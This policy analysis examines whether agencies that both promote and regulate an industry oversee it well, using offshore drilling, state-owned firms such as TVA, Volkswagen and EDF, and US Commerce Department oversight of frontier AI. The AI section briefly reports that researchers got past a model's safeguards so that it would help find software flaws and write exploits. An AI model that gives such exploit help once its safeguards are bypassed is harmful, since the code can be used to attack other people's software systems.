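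GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2017) blamed some of the bureau's problems on weak leadership. In 2012, the bureau began developing a way to direct inspectors to the riskiest platforms, but it halted the trial in 2016 because the risk model was of doubtful use and the instructions were unclear. Headquarters had not properly consulted regional staff experienced in such inspections. The bureau also tried three times to develop measures of its own performance but had adopted none by late 2016. It was not responsible for leasing or royalties during these years, so those duties could not have distracted it.

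The bureau eventually fixed many of these problems, and GAO marked its recommendations from both reports as implemented. GAO also removed the restructuring of offshore oversight from its list of high-risk government activities, after the bureau had organised a program of more than 180 reforms. *Offshore Oil and Gas Oversight Removed from GAO High Risk List*, from the Energy Workforce & Technology Council, an industry group, describes the program.

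The bureau's other work fell behind. GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* (2021) found that the bureau had no robust process for overseeing about 8,600 miles of active pipelines on the Gulf floor. In February 2024, GAO reported that companies had missed the deadlines to plug or remove more than 2,700 wells and 500 platforms. According to the Oil & Gas Journal (2024), these were over three-quarters of the idle or expired structures in the Gulf's federal waters, and GAO partly blamed lax oversight. An old pipeline or unplugged well may cause no trouble for years, so even an agency whose only job is safety can keep putting such work off.

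A National Academies committee was more favourable. It judged in 2023 that the industry was managing the risk of a catastrophe considerably better than in 2010, and it counted the creation of a bureau devoted to safety among the improvements. But it mostly placed the industry as a whole at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of how well companies managed different parts of this risk.

The committee had to rely on its members' judgment because there was too little data. Serious incidents were infrequent, and some kinds, such as losing control of a well, varied so much from year to year that the National Academies called the trends inconclusive. The committee also noticed that the bureau had promoted a safety culture energetically between 2012 and 2016 but did not appear to have focused on it since. This is consistent with interest in safety fading as time passes after an accident, whatever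 the agency's structure.

Some of the remaining weaknesses are in the bureau's legal powers. Contractors do at least 80 percent of the work offshore, but the bureau can impose its safety management rules only on the companies that operate the leases. Congress did not adopt a proposal to fund safety regulation through fees on the industry. The committee did praise the bureau's process for reviewing deepwater projects, which considers safety before operations begin. But that process dates from the MMS, so the combined agency could evidently regulate well in some areas.

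### Why disasters make poor experiments

Governments often split agencies after a disaster, when other changes are also under way, which makes it hard to learn what the split achieved. After Deepwater Horizon, the government made companies adopt formal safety management systems and tightened its well-control rules. The industry set up a safety centre, spent billions of dollars on the ability to cap a leaking well, and updated more than 250 standards. Companies retired more than 1,800 older wells in shallow water. A combined agency could have written the same rules, and the companies had their own reasons to act after the disaster.

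Large accidents are also too rare for a count of them to show much about whether a split worked. Suppose, with invented figures, that a spill on this scale has a 1 in 40 chance of happening each year, and that splitting the agency halves the risk. The chance of going 15 years with no such spill is then 68 percent if the agency stays whole and 83 percent if it is split. Since 15 years with no spill is likely in either case, it would be weak evidence that the split had worked.

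Governments may decide to reorganise an agency before anyone has established the cause of an accident. Salazar announced the division of the MMS in May 2010, months before BP permanently closed its well and before the presidential commission on the spill had reported. Within weeks of the Fukushima accident, critics made a similar complaint about Japan's nuclear regulator, which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. They may have been right, but after an accident people look for conflicting missions at the agency that failed and rarely check how many agencies with similar missions have avoided disaster.

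People who blame an agency's failures on its having several jobs may overlook failures by agencies with fewer. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics argued that monetary policy had distracted the Federal Reserve from supervising banks. But the Securities and Exchange Commission had no role in monetary policy, and like the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, it failed to stop the investment bank Lehman Brothers from using accounting tricks to hide its debts, as Representative Bachus told a congressional hearing in March 2010.

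### Putting leasing and safety back together

On 10 July 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum merged the offshore leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration. The order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, keeps revenue collection separate to avoid conflicts of interest. The order's main rationale is efficiency, since the two bureaus had duplicate leaders, computer systems and support staff even though they worked from the same cities and had overlapping workforces.

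Carrigan's evidence suggests that this is backwards if the aim is to prevent conflict. Revenue collection had little influence on inspectors, whereas leasing and safety shared a division and competed for its budget. The department has a better argument on coordination, since Carrigan warned in 2012 that separating leasing from safety might bring back the problems that existed before the MMS.

The department also argues that reviews of the spill traced it mainly to operational failures by companies, not to the structure of the MMS. But the National Academies say the independent studies focused on failures of management, organisation and regulation. The companies made the mistakes that led to the blowout, but the MMS was supposed to catch such mistakes, so the companies' responsibility does not settle whether a differently organised regulator would have done better.

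Two days before the order, senior Democrats in Congress asked GAO to investigate whether the merger could weaken oversight (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026). Critics see the merger as a reversal of key reforms made after the spill (Stevenson, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, 2026). They have some reason to worry about its purpose, since the department expects the merger to advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities as well as safety.

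The merger may still be a better test of structure than the split was, because no disaster prompted it, the existing safety regulations remain in force, and the new agency starts with the staff of the old ones. Researchers could compare how often inspectors impose penalties, how long they spend on each platform, and how many people move from safety to leasing before and after the merger. They would have to allow for the administration's desire for more drilling, which could have put just as much pressure on a separate safety bureau. The test also depends on the new agency's director, who has until April 2027 to settle its internal structure and could still give the safety staff their own line of command.

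## Is a company harder to regulate when the state owns it or treats it as a national champion?

A company that the state owns outright is usually somewhat harder to regulate than a similar private one. In the United States, publicly owned power plants, hospitals and water utilities break environmental rules more often than private ones. In Europe, regulators around 2000 tended to set more generous prices for telephone companies that their governments owned. Much less evidence exists about small public stakes, or about companies that a government champions without owning. But state ownership does not rule out strict regulation. In 2016, France's nuclear regulator made EDF shut reactors for tests, although the state owned about 85 percent of the company.

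### The Tennessee Valley Authority and the EPA

Making a separate agency responsible for safety helps only if that agency can enforce its rules. In their 1977 essay *Can the government regulate itself?*, in the National Affairs archive, James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal doubted that one public agency could make another change its behaviour. One of their examples was the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company, which burned a great deal of coal and fought the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) over the pollution.

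Koppell (1998), in *Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions*, divides Wilson and Rachal's argument into four obstacles to regulating a public agency such as the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). First, the government can threaten to stop paying a private hospital, but other agencies had no funds to withhold from TVA, which paid for its power program from its own earnings and bonds. Second, TVA had a competing goal of supplying cheap electricity to a poor region. Third, the regulator had no control over TVA's budget, staff or structure. Fourth, an agency in trouble could look for allies elsewhere in the government. Wilson and Rachal concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible", and suggested that people who want more regulation might do better to leave businesses in private hands.

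TVA had a competing goal from the start. Wilson and Richardson explain in *Public Ownership vs. Energy Conservation* that governments traditionally took over electricity companies to lower prices, and only later asked utilities to serve other purposes. Scrubbers remove sulphur dioxide from a power plant's exhaust, but they raise the cost of electricity without producing any more of it. TVA's managers would therefore have seen installing them as doing their main job worse.

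In the 1970s, the EPA wanted coal plants to reduce their sulphur dioxide emissions permanently. Utilities preferred to build tall chimneys that spread the gas over a wider area, and to cut emissions or switch to cleaner fuel only when the air was bad. Kentucky's pollution plan would have allowed this, so the EPA rejected that part of it. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) and other utilities sued. In *Big Rivers Electric Corp. v. EPA*, a federal appeals court upheld the EPA's position, according to the Environmental Law Reporter.

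TVA had some advantages that a private utility lacked. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act required federal facilities in Kentucky, including TVA's plants, to meet the state's air pollution limits but not to obtain its permits. Kentucky could therefore set a limit for a TVA plant but lacked the usual means of enforcing it. Congress closed this gap in 1977. But after TVA lost a series of court cases over the Tellico Dam, which threatened an endangered fish, Congress exempted the dam from the law protecting the fish, and TVA finished it.

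Ownership alone does not explain how TVA behaved. *EPA, TVA and Pollution Control* (Durant, 1981) compares TVA's responses to two EPA policies in the 1970s. TVA complied fairly quickly with limits on the warm water its plants released, but resisted the sulphur dioxide rules for years. The owner and the regulator were the same in both cases. Durant concluded that federal agencies can be made "distinctly vulnerable" to regulation, and that their resistance is not always as harmful as people assume.

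The sulphur dispute eased after President Carter appointed S. David Freeman, who favoured a settlement, to TVA's board in 1977. A private utility's shareholders would not have replaced a director to please the EPA. A president to whom both the regulator and a state-owned company answer can therefore make regulation easier as well as harder.

TVA's record remained imperfect. In April 2011, the EPA (2011) announced a settlement with TVA over alleged Clean Air Act violations at 11 of its coal plants. TVA expected to spend $3 billion to $5 billion on pollution controls, which the EPA estimated would prevent 1,200 to 3,000 premature deaths a year. But American Electric Power, a private company, had agreed to a similarly expensive settlement in 2007.

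Koppell's main objection to Wilson and Rachal is that their examples were all public bodies, so they could not show that private companies were any easier to regulate. Private companies also have allies in Congress, and a threat to cut off a hospital's funding is hard to carry out when patients depend on the hospital. Koppell compared a small number of published case studies and found no dramatic differences in how public and private bodies were regulated, although the public cases differed in their culture and in how far courts were involved. Settling the question would require many more cases.

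### Thousands of plants, hospitals and water utilities

Konisky and Teodoro's *When Governments Regulate Governments* provided the missing comparison between public and private facilities that do much the same work under the same rules. It used EPA records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and on 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013. It controlled for differences such as a facility's size, its state, its past violations, and local poverty and unemployment.

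| Outcome | Public compared with private | Clear statistical difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Plants and hospitals breaking air pollution rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Plants and hospitals with high-priority violations | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Violators of air rules receiving any sanction | 1% less likely | No |
| Violators of air rules receiving a fine | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Water utilities' health violations | 14% more | Yes |
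| Water utilities' testing and reporting violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Water violators facing formal enforcement | 3% less likely | No |

Some of these differences look larger as percentages than they are. About 11 percent of the plants and hospitals broke air pollution rules in a typical year, and public ownership raised the likelihood by roughly one percentage point. At a typical water utility, public ownership added only about 0.02 health violations a year, or one every 50 years. The gap in testing and reporting is more revealing because those failures depend mostly on management, whereas a health violation may result from a polluted river.

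The evidence on enforcement is weaker than the evidence on violations. Public plants and hospitals were much less likely to be fined than private ones, but about as likely to receive some kind of sanction. For water utilities, the gap in formal enforcement could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). Konisky and Teodoro still count it as support for their theory because their data cover almost every large water utility rather than a sample. The gap did exist in the four years they studied, but that is a poor basis for expecting it elsewhere. The difference in air violations was also no longer statistically significant when they included every type of large polluter, perhaps because a city incinerator and a private smelter have little in common.

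Their explanation starts with politics: new equipment is harder for a city utility to fund than for a private one, even when it costs the same. A private utility that needs new filters can usually pass the cost on to customers, if necessary by applying to the body that regulates its prices. The manager of a city utility has to persuade elected officials to raise water rates or taxes, and voters may punish those officials for it.

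A public body also has less to lose by breaking the rules, because it has less to fear from competitors or investors and a better chance of persuading a court or legislature to overturn a penalty. This gives the regulator less reason to impose one. The regulator also cannot credibly threaten to close the only water utility in town. If it fines the utility, the public it is supposed to protect pays, and there may be less money left for water filters. Officials may also sympathise with the utility, since they know how hard it is to get money out of a city council.

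Of the 4,329 public facilities in the study, local governments owned 3,960, or 91 percent, and the federal government owned about 3 percent. A city cannot dismiss the head of the EPA or cut the agency's budget, so the study provides little evidence about whether a national government would use its power over a regulator to protect its investment. Much of what the study found may have happened because the owners were short of money and regulators understood why.

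That affects which remedies make sense. Teodoro and Konisky (2015), in *Environmental Regulation*, suggest subsidies for compliance, stronger leadership at public agencies, different incentives for regulators, and privatisation. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, Konisky warns that privatisation can cause problems such as less accountability and overspending on infrastructure. A subsidy would help a poor town that cannot afford filters, but it would not solve the problem of a rich national company whose owner does not want a product stopped.

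### European telephone companies and their owners

Telecommunications is a better test of that second problem, because national governments owned the companies and also created the regulators. Most EU governments opened their telephone markets to competition in 1998, before they had sold all their shares in the old monopolies. A new company had to pay the old monopoly for each minute its customers spent calling people on the old network. A high charge protected the monopoly's profits and could put the newcomer out of business. Regulators had the final say over these charges, which were supposed to reflect costs under EU law.

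*The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes* (Edwards and Waverman, 2006) examined the charges in 15 countries from 1997 to 2003. The charges had little relation to population density, one of the main influences on the cost of running a network, and were more closely related to ownership. With a regulator of average independence, a fully state-owned company could charge about 0.38 eurocents a minute more than a fully private one, a considerable advantage when the average charge was 1.07 eurocents.

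EU law already required countries to separate their telecoms regulators from the companies and from the officials who managed the state's shares. The advantage existed anyway, but it varied with how well each country protected its regulator from the government. Edwards and Waverman scored this protection by giving up to one point for each of 12 features, including fixed terms for the regulator's members, funding from industry fees, adequate staff, and a role for the legislature in appointments.

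Each extra point of independence reduced a fully state-owned company's advantage by about 0.34 eurocents, so a regulator one point above average would have removed nearly all of it. A simpler calculation, which did not correct for other national differences that might have affected both independence and charges, gave an advantage of 0.46 eurocents and a reduction of 0.20 per point, so removing the advantage would take a little over two points. Where the state had sold all its shares, greater independence made no clear difference to the charges. One would expect this pattern if the danger came from a government protecting its investment.

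The overall pattern is more reliable than the precise figures. The study had only 101 observations, and many recorded the same rules as the year before. Edwards and Waverman tried to correct for hidden differences between countries by using whether each score fell in the bottom, middle or top third of the sample. Because that ranking comes from the scores themselves, it may carry over some of the bias it was meant to remove. An earlier study by Johannes Bauer, using a single year's data from the same 15 countries, also found higher charges where the state owned more of the company, but it found no benefit from independence.

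The scores also measure formal rules, which may differ from practice. Britain scored below average even though most experts regarded its regulator as Europe's most independent. Edwards and Waverman suspect that countries with weak traditions of independence write stronger rules to reassure investors. If so, a country could copy the rules without getting the same results.

A government that is about to sell its shares in a company has a particular reason to keep the price up. Michael Beesley, who advised the British government on opening its markets, reportedly remarked that "privatization is the enemy of liberalization". The temptation to protect a company may therefore be strongest just before the state sells it, even though ministers might claim at that point that the conflict of interest is about to end.

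### How a small stake differs from full ownership

Evidence about full ownership applies only imperfectly to a government that holds a tenth or a fifth of a company. Konisky and Teodoro classified each facility only as public or private. Edwards and Waverman measured the size of each government's stake. If the advantage grows in proportion to the stake, their results imply that a 20 percent owner would get a fifth of the full advantage, or about 0.08 eurocents a minute. But in 2003, only three of the 15 governments held stakes between zero and 20 percent, so the data provide very little evidence about whether the advantage is proportional.

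Some of the reasons public bodies are hard to regulate weaken quickly as the state's stake shrinks. A company with mostly private shareholders can raise money without asking voters, and it faces pressure from competitors and its share price. A fine also takes money from private shareholders instead of only moving public money around. If the state owns a fraction *s* of a company and collects a fine of *F*, it loses up to *sF* through its shares, so it ends up at least (1 − *s*)*F* better off. With a 12 percent stake, the state keeps at least 88 percent of the fine, while with full ownership it may gain nothing.

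Unlike a fine, an order to stop selling a product brings the state no revenue. If the order costs the company €1 billion, a state with a 12 percent stake loses about €120 million. A state that owns part of a company may therefore accept fines but resist the measures that would protect people most directly. Ministers may also care far more about jobs and prestige than about the value of the state's shares, in which case the size of the stake is a poor guide to how they will behave.

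### Volkswagen, Lower Saxony and the vehicle authority

Volkswagen is a natural test of partial ownership. The German state of Lower Saxony, where the company is based, owned about 12 percent of its capital but held 20 percent of the votes. That was enough to block major decisions, which required more than 80 percent. The state's premier, Stephan Weil, held one of its two seats on the supervisory board, which oversees the company's managers.

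In September 2015, the EPA accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test. The American case eventually covered about 590,000 diesel vehicles, according to European Sources Online. Researchers had driven some of the cars on ordinary roads and measured far more pollution than the laboratory tests showed. Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority, which approves new models, had not found the software.

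The German authority did act once the deception was public. According to a document that the Bundestag, the German parliament, collected for its inquiry, the authority confirmed the violation, which Volkswagen had admitted, and ordered the company to remove the software and make the cars comply with the law. Volkswagen recalled about 2.4 million of them in Germany.

Lower Saxony's shares probably do not explain the earlier failure, because the authority reported to the federal transport ministry, and the federal government had sold its last Volkswagen shares in 1988. Weil could not appoint the authority's head or set its budget. His Social Democrats and the party of the federal transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, were usually rivals, though they were then partners in the federal coalition. The Bundestag's *Stenografisches Protokoll der 25. Sitzung* (2017) lists both men as witnesses on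 the same day, Weil for the shareholder and Dobrindt for the regulator.

The failure extended well beyond Volkswagen. The European Parliament (2017) found that most diesel cars' nitrogen oxide emissions differed greatly between the laboratory and the road. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Germany*, the Parliament's inquiry concluded that member states had broken EU law by failing to organise effective checks on cars already on sale. In *Dieselgate inquiry backs establishment of EU testing regulator*, Transport & Environment accuses national authorities of giving Fiat special treatment too. The group campaigns for cleaner transport and is not a neutral source, but the example matters because the Italian state owned no shares in Fiat.

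Regulators seem to have treated important domestic carmakers leniently whether or not a government held shares in them. The reason could be concern for jobs, the industry's influence or a shortage of testing staff. The EPA had no American champion to protect in this case, but it also had stricter limits on nitrogen oxides and more power to punish, so comparing it with Germany cannot isolate the effect of national loyalty.

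The German inquiry did little to settle the matter. Its majority came from the governing coalition and planned to clear the government and blame inadequate European rules. The Left and the Greens each attached a dissent to the roughly 700-page report, according to Ddorf-Aktuell's *Düsseldorfer Uni*. Members of parliament have an obvious reason to be gentle with ministers from their own parties, and the opposition has an obvious reason to be harsh.

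Lower Saxony's stake in Volkswagen influenced how the state government behaved. In October 2015, Weil's office sent the company a draft of his planned speech to the state parliament about the scandal. Weil later said this was to avoid factual mistakes that could harm Volkswagen in its American legal cases, and that the speech remained critical. The precaution was reasonable for a board member, but less reassuring from the head of a government whose parliament wanted an independent account.

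In June 2018, prosecutors in Braunschweig, a city in Lower Saxony, fined Volkswagen €1 billion, which went to the state's treasury. As a 12 percent owner, Lower Saxony would have borne at most about €120 million of this through its shares, so it gained far more than it lost. The prosecutors worked for a state that owned part of the company, yet they imposed one of the largest corporate penalties in German history. By then, though, American authorities had collected much more from Volkswagen and its guilt was no longer in doubt, so punishing it was easier than being the first to expose it would have been.

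### Wirecard, a champion without state shareholders

Like Boeing in the United States, the German payments company Wirecard was a national champion with no state shareholders. In 2018, it replaced Commerzbank, one of the country's oldest banks, in the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 largest listed companies. Germany had few large technology companies, and many politicians were proud of Wirecard.

The *Financial Times* began publishing allegations of false accounting at Wirecard's Singapore office in January 2019, and the share price dropped. On 18 February, BaFin, the German financial regulator, banned investors from taking new short positions in the company for two months, the first time it had imposed such a ban to protect a single company's shares. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price, so they profit if bad news turns out to be true. In April,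 BaFin also filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists for suspected market manipulation.

Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion supposedly in its bank accounts probably did not exist. BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, had used its powers against critics who were right about the company. Many investors had taken BaFin's ban on short-selling Wirecard shares as a sign that the regulator believed the company's version of events.

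In November 2020, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, published a review of Germany's supervision of Wirecard's accounts. ESMA was concerned about the independence of BaFin, the German financial regulator, because it reported to the finance ministry so often and in such detail, sometimes before acting. ESMA also criticised BaFin for not knowing enough about the shareholdings of its employees, some of whom had been trading Wirecard's shares.

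The government had supported Wirecard. Chancellor Angela Merkel raised the company's plan to enter the Chinese market during a visit to Beijing in September 2019, seven months after the ban. She told the Bundestag's inquiry in 2021 that Wirecard had received no special treatment and that she had not known of serious irregularities at the time. Supporting domestic companies was normal on such trips. The opposition parties on the inquiry blamed the government for a collective failure of supervision, while the governing parties put more of the blame on the fraudsters and the auditors.

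None of this shows that a minister told BaFin to protect a national champion. Munich prosecutors had passed on a warning from Wirecard that speculators were preparing another attack. ESMA, which had no German champion to protect, also approved the ban in February 2019. Oversight of Wirecard was also divided. BaFin supervised its small bank but classed the parent as a technology company, and a private panel made the first checks on the group's accounts.

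The company's status as a national champion may still have influenced BaFin in a subtler way. BaFin heard two competing stories, one from a celebrated German company and the other from foreign journalists and investors who stood to gain from its fall. An official who thinks of the company as a national success will find its story easier to believe, even without instructions from above. That would help explain why BaFin treated the short sellers as the main threat instead of investigating both sides equally hard. Selling a state stake could not have prevented this, because the state owned no shares. The government responded by replacing BaFin's leaders, giving the agency stronger powers over company accounts and restricting its employees' trading.

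### When France's regulator shut EDF's reactors

In 2016, EDF ran all 58 of France's power reactors, which supplied about three-quarters of the country's electricity, and the French state owned about 85 percent of the company. By Wilson and Rachal's reasoning, EDF should have been exceptionally difficult to regulate, because nobody could threaten to put it out of business and the government would bear much of any loss.

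In April 2015, France's Nuclear Safety Authority (ASN) announced a defect in the vessel of a new reactor at Flamanville in Normandy. Steel in the vessel's top and bottom contained too much carbon in places, which makes steel less able to resist a spreading crack. ASN then asked EDF to look for the same defect elsewhere. The search found 18 operating reactors with suspect parts in their steam generators, the vessels where heat from the reactor boils water to drive the turbines.

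EDF had already shut several of these reactors for testing. On 18 October 2016, ASN ordered it to test five more within three months, which meant shutting them down before their next refuelling stops. Winter was approaching, electricity prices were rising and about a third of the fleet was out of service at times that autumn, including reactors down for ordinary maintenance. EDF cut its forecasts of output and earnings. In December, ASN began to let the reactors restart under extra operating precautions.

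The regulator's legal position helped. Until 2006, a department under government ministers oversaw French nuclear safety. A law that year turned ASN into an independent authority run by five commissioners with six-year terms. The president appointed three of them, and the heads of the two houses of parliament chose one each. Commissioners could not serve a second term, so they had no reason to please the government in the hope of reappointment, and the government could not dismiss them over a decision it disliked. Several of these features are also on Edwards and Waverman's list.

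ASN also had expert advice that did not come from EDF. A separate public institute for radiation protection and nuclear safety analysed the steel and the company's calculations. The American AEC's regulatory staff had no similar source of advice when they wanted emergency cooling tests in the 1960s.

The hazard mattered too, because carbon in steel can be measured. Once ASN had published the results from Flamanville, it would have been hard to explain why similar parts elsewhere did not need testing. The Fukushima disaster had also happened only five years earlier. And because EDF had dozens of reactors, France could stop five of them and rely on the others, along with gas plants and imports. A regulator of a state-owned company with a single vital product would have had a harder choice.

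Many of the suspect parts came from a forge at Le Creusot that belonged to Areva, another company the state controlled. A review found irregularities in the forge's quality records going back to the 1960s, which inspectors had missed for decades. ASN's independence let it respond firmly to the defect, but had not helped it find the defect sooner.

The Flamanville vessel tested ASN in a different way, because rejecting it could have ended the state's most important reactor project. In the 2016 shutdowns, EDF had lost a few months of output from reactors that everyone expected to run again. EDF had installed the Flamanville vessel in 2014, before tests revealed the excess carbon, and replacing it would have meant taking apart much of a plant that was already years late and billions of euros over budget. ASN accepted the vessel in 2018 after further analysis, and its engineers may well have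 been right that the steel was strong enough. It required EDF to make additional checks and replace the lid by the end of 2024, but later let EDF keep the original lid until the reactor's first long maintenance stop.

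## Where do governments now both finance and oversee frontier AI?

The US Commerce Department combines promotion and regulation of AI more than any other body in Washington. It has bought part of the chipmaker Intel, helps American companies sell AI abroad, licenses exports of advanced chips and houses the federal centre that tests AI models. In June 2026, it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models for about two weeks. South Korea's science ministry, the European Commission and Britain's technology department also fund and oversee AI. The US government does not appear to own a share of any company that builds frontier models, although President Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI's chief executive raised the idea in 2026.

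### What Commerce has bought

In August 2025, the US Commerce Department turned a subsidy for Intel into a shareholding. It had allocated the company about $11 billion under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law meant to rebuild American chip manufacturing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the administration would take money President Biden had planned to give away and "turn that into equity for the American people", Manufacturing Dive reported.

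The US government agreed to take 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump says US government will take 10% stake in Intel* (2025). That came to $8.9 billion for 9.9 percent of the company, about a fifth below the market price. Project Blue's *US government acquires 9.9% stake in Intel* (2025) divides the total into $5.7 billion of grants that Intel had won but not yet received and $3.2 billion from a program called Secure Enclave.

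Intel describes the government's ownership as passive. According to S&P Global, the government has no board seat or special right to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The government also received warrants to buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share if the company gives up majority ownership of its manufacturing business.

These terms limit the government's control over Intel but not its financial interest. Each $1 change in Intel's share price changes the value of the government's stake by about $433 million. In May 2024, when the government owned no Intel shares, the Commerce Department revoked a licence that had let the company sell chips to the Chinese firm Huawei. A similar decision today could reduce the value of the government's stake.

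The quantum computing stakes were at an earlier stage when Commerce announced them. On 21 May 2026, the Department of Commerce (2026) published letters of intent with nine companies for $2.013 billion under the same CHIPS Act. IBM would get $1 billion for a new factory subsidiary and GlobalFoundries $375 million. Six smaller companies would get up to $100 million each, and a seventh up to $38 million. In return, the department would take a minority, non-controlling stake in each company. The letters were non-binding, as Quantum Computing Report's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes $2 Billion CHIPS Investment* points out, so they transferred no shares.

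Press coverage soon blurred that distinction. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a Cato Institute estimate that the administration held stakes in roughly 20 private companies, and names IBM and GlobalFoundries among them. The estimate may therefore slightly exceed the number of completed deals. It also covers several kinds of interest, including warrants and "golden" shares, which give a government special rights such as a veto.

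None of the nine quantum companies is a frontier AI developer, though IBM publishes smaller AI models. The Miami Herald reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of Commerce, administers the companies' awards. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models. NIST therefore arranges public investment in some technology companies while testing the products of others. If Commerce bought shares in an AI developer through the same office, one director would oversee both the investment and the testing.

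### Selling AI, licensing chips and testing models

In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data centres, models and applications, and the government helps find financing and foreign buyers for the packages it selects. The program's mandate is promotional, since it succeeds when other countries buy more American AI.

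Another part of the department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, decides which advanced chips may be exported and to whom. The government doesn't usually earn money by approving a sale, but in August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. That December, Trump said that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip there in exchange for 25 percent. Under such terms, the government gives up revenue when it refuses a licence, even if it owns no part of the company.

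Congress has begun to look harder at these exports. In early December 2026, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of chips to China through the company Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known of it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Lutnick is due before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December.

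CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, in an announcement that called the new centre "pro-innovation". It tests models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. Lutnick also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. CAISI therefore has a small mandate to promote the interests of companies whose models it tests. It had no power to stop a release when Lutnick gave it that job, so the conflict between the two roles has mattered less than it would in a licensing body.

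### The order against Anthropic

Commerce has nevertheless used its export powers to stop frontier models. On 12 June 2026, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use the company's Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm analysis, traces the order to a warning from another American company. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Without those safeguards, users could get help finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

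The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

On 26 June, Commerce let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls four days later. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release. Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a standard that could cover much more than safety.

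The order's legal basis is doubtful. Commerce concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count as exporting it. A pending bill would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some members of Congress thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented. If the courts accept this use, the Commerce Secretary can halt access to a model without a new regulator or statute.

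Few people had to approve the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed it and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

Commerce was supposed to help American AI companies sell abroad, but it cut Anthropic off from every foreign customer. A department that promotes an industry is therefore not always lenient towards it. However, the government owned no part of Anthropic and was already in a dispute with it. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. It is hard to know whether Commerce would have treated a favoured company, or one it partly owned, the same way.

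### Reviews run from the White House

Other agencies lead the rest of the federal government's work on frontier models. On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Anthropic letter, Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives the lead on secure deployment to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, which consult Commerce through NIST.

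The order's title and aims both combine promotion and oversight. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that the order links better security to maintaining American leadership in AI. Security often supports that leadership, since a stolen model helps a rival, but the two aims conflict when a security review would delay an American model and let a foreign one overtake it.

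In late September, the White House issued a second order and announced an accord with the industry. At the launch, the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord, which at first had no deadlines.

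In early December, the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed with the six companies on the dates that Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By the end of December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Because each company hires its own auditor, this oversight is weaker than inspection by an official the company cannot dismiss.

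Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. Intelligence chiefs don't normally promote AI exports or hold shares in chipmakers, so Clayton has less of a conflict of interest than Lutnick. But both men work for Trump, who has a similar conflict because in June he talked of taking shares in some of the companies that signed the accord.

### Where Congress would put a regulator

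All three major frontier AI proposals in Congress would create a new regulator inside the Commerce Department. None had become law by early December 2026. The table draws on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What the regulator or secretary could do | Who would test models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Set safety standards, block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside the companies |
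| MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff | Require approval before the release of an advanced model | Independent verification organisations |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Trahan | Block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |

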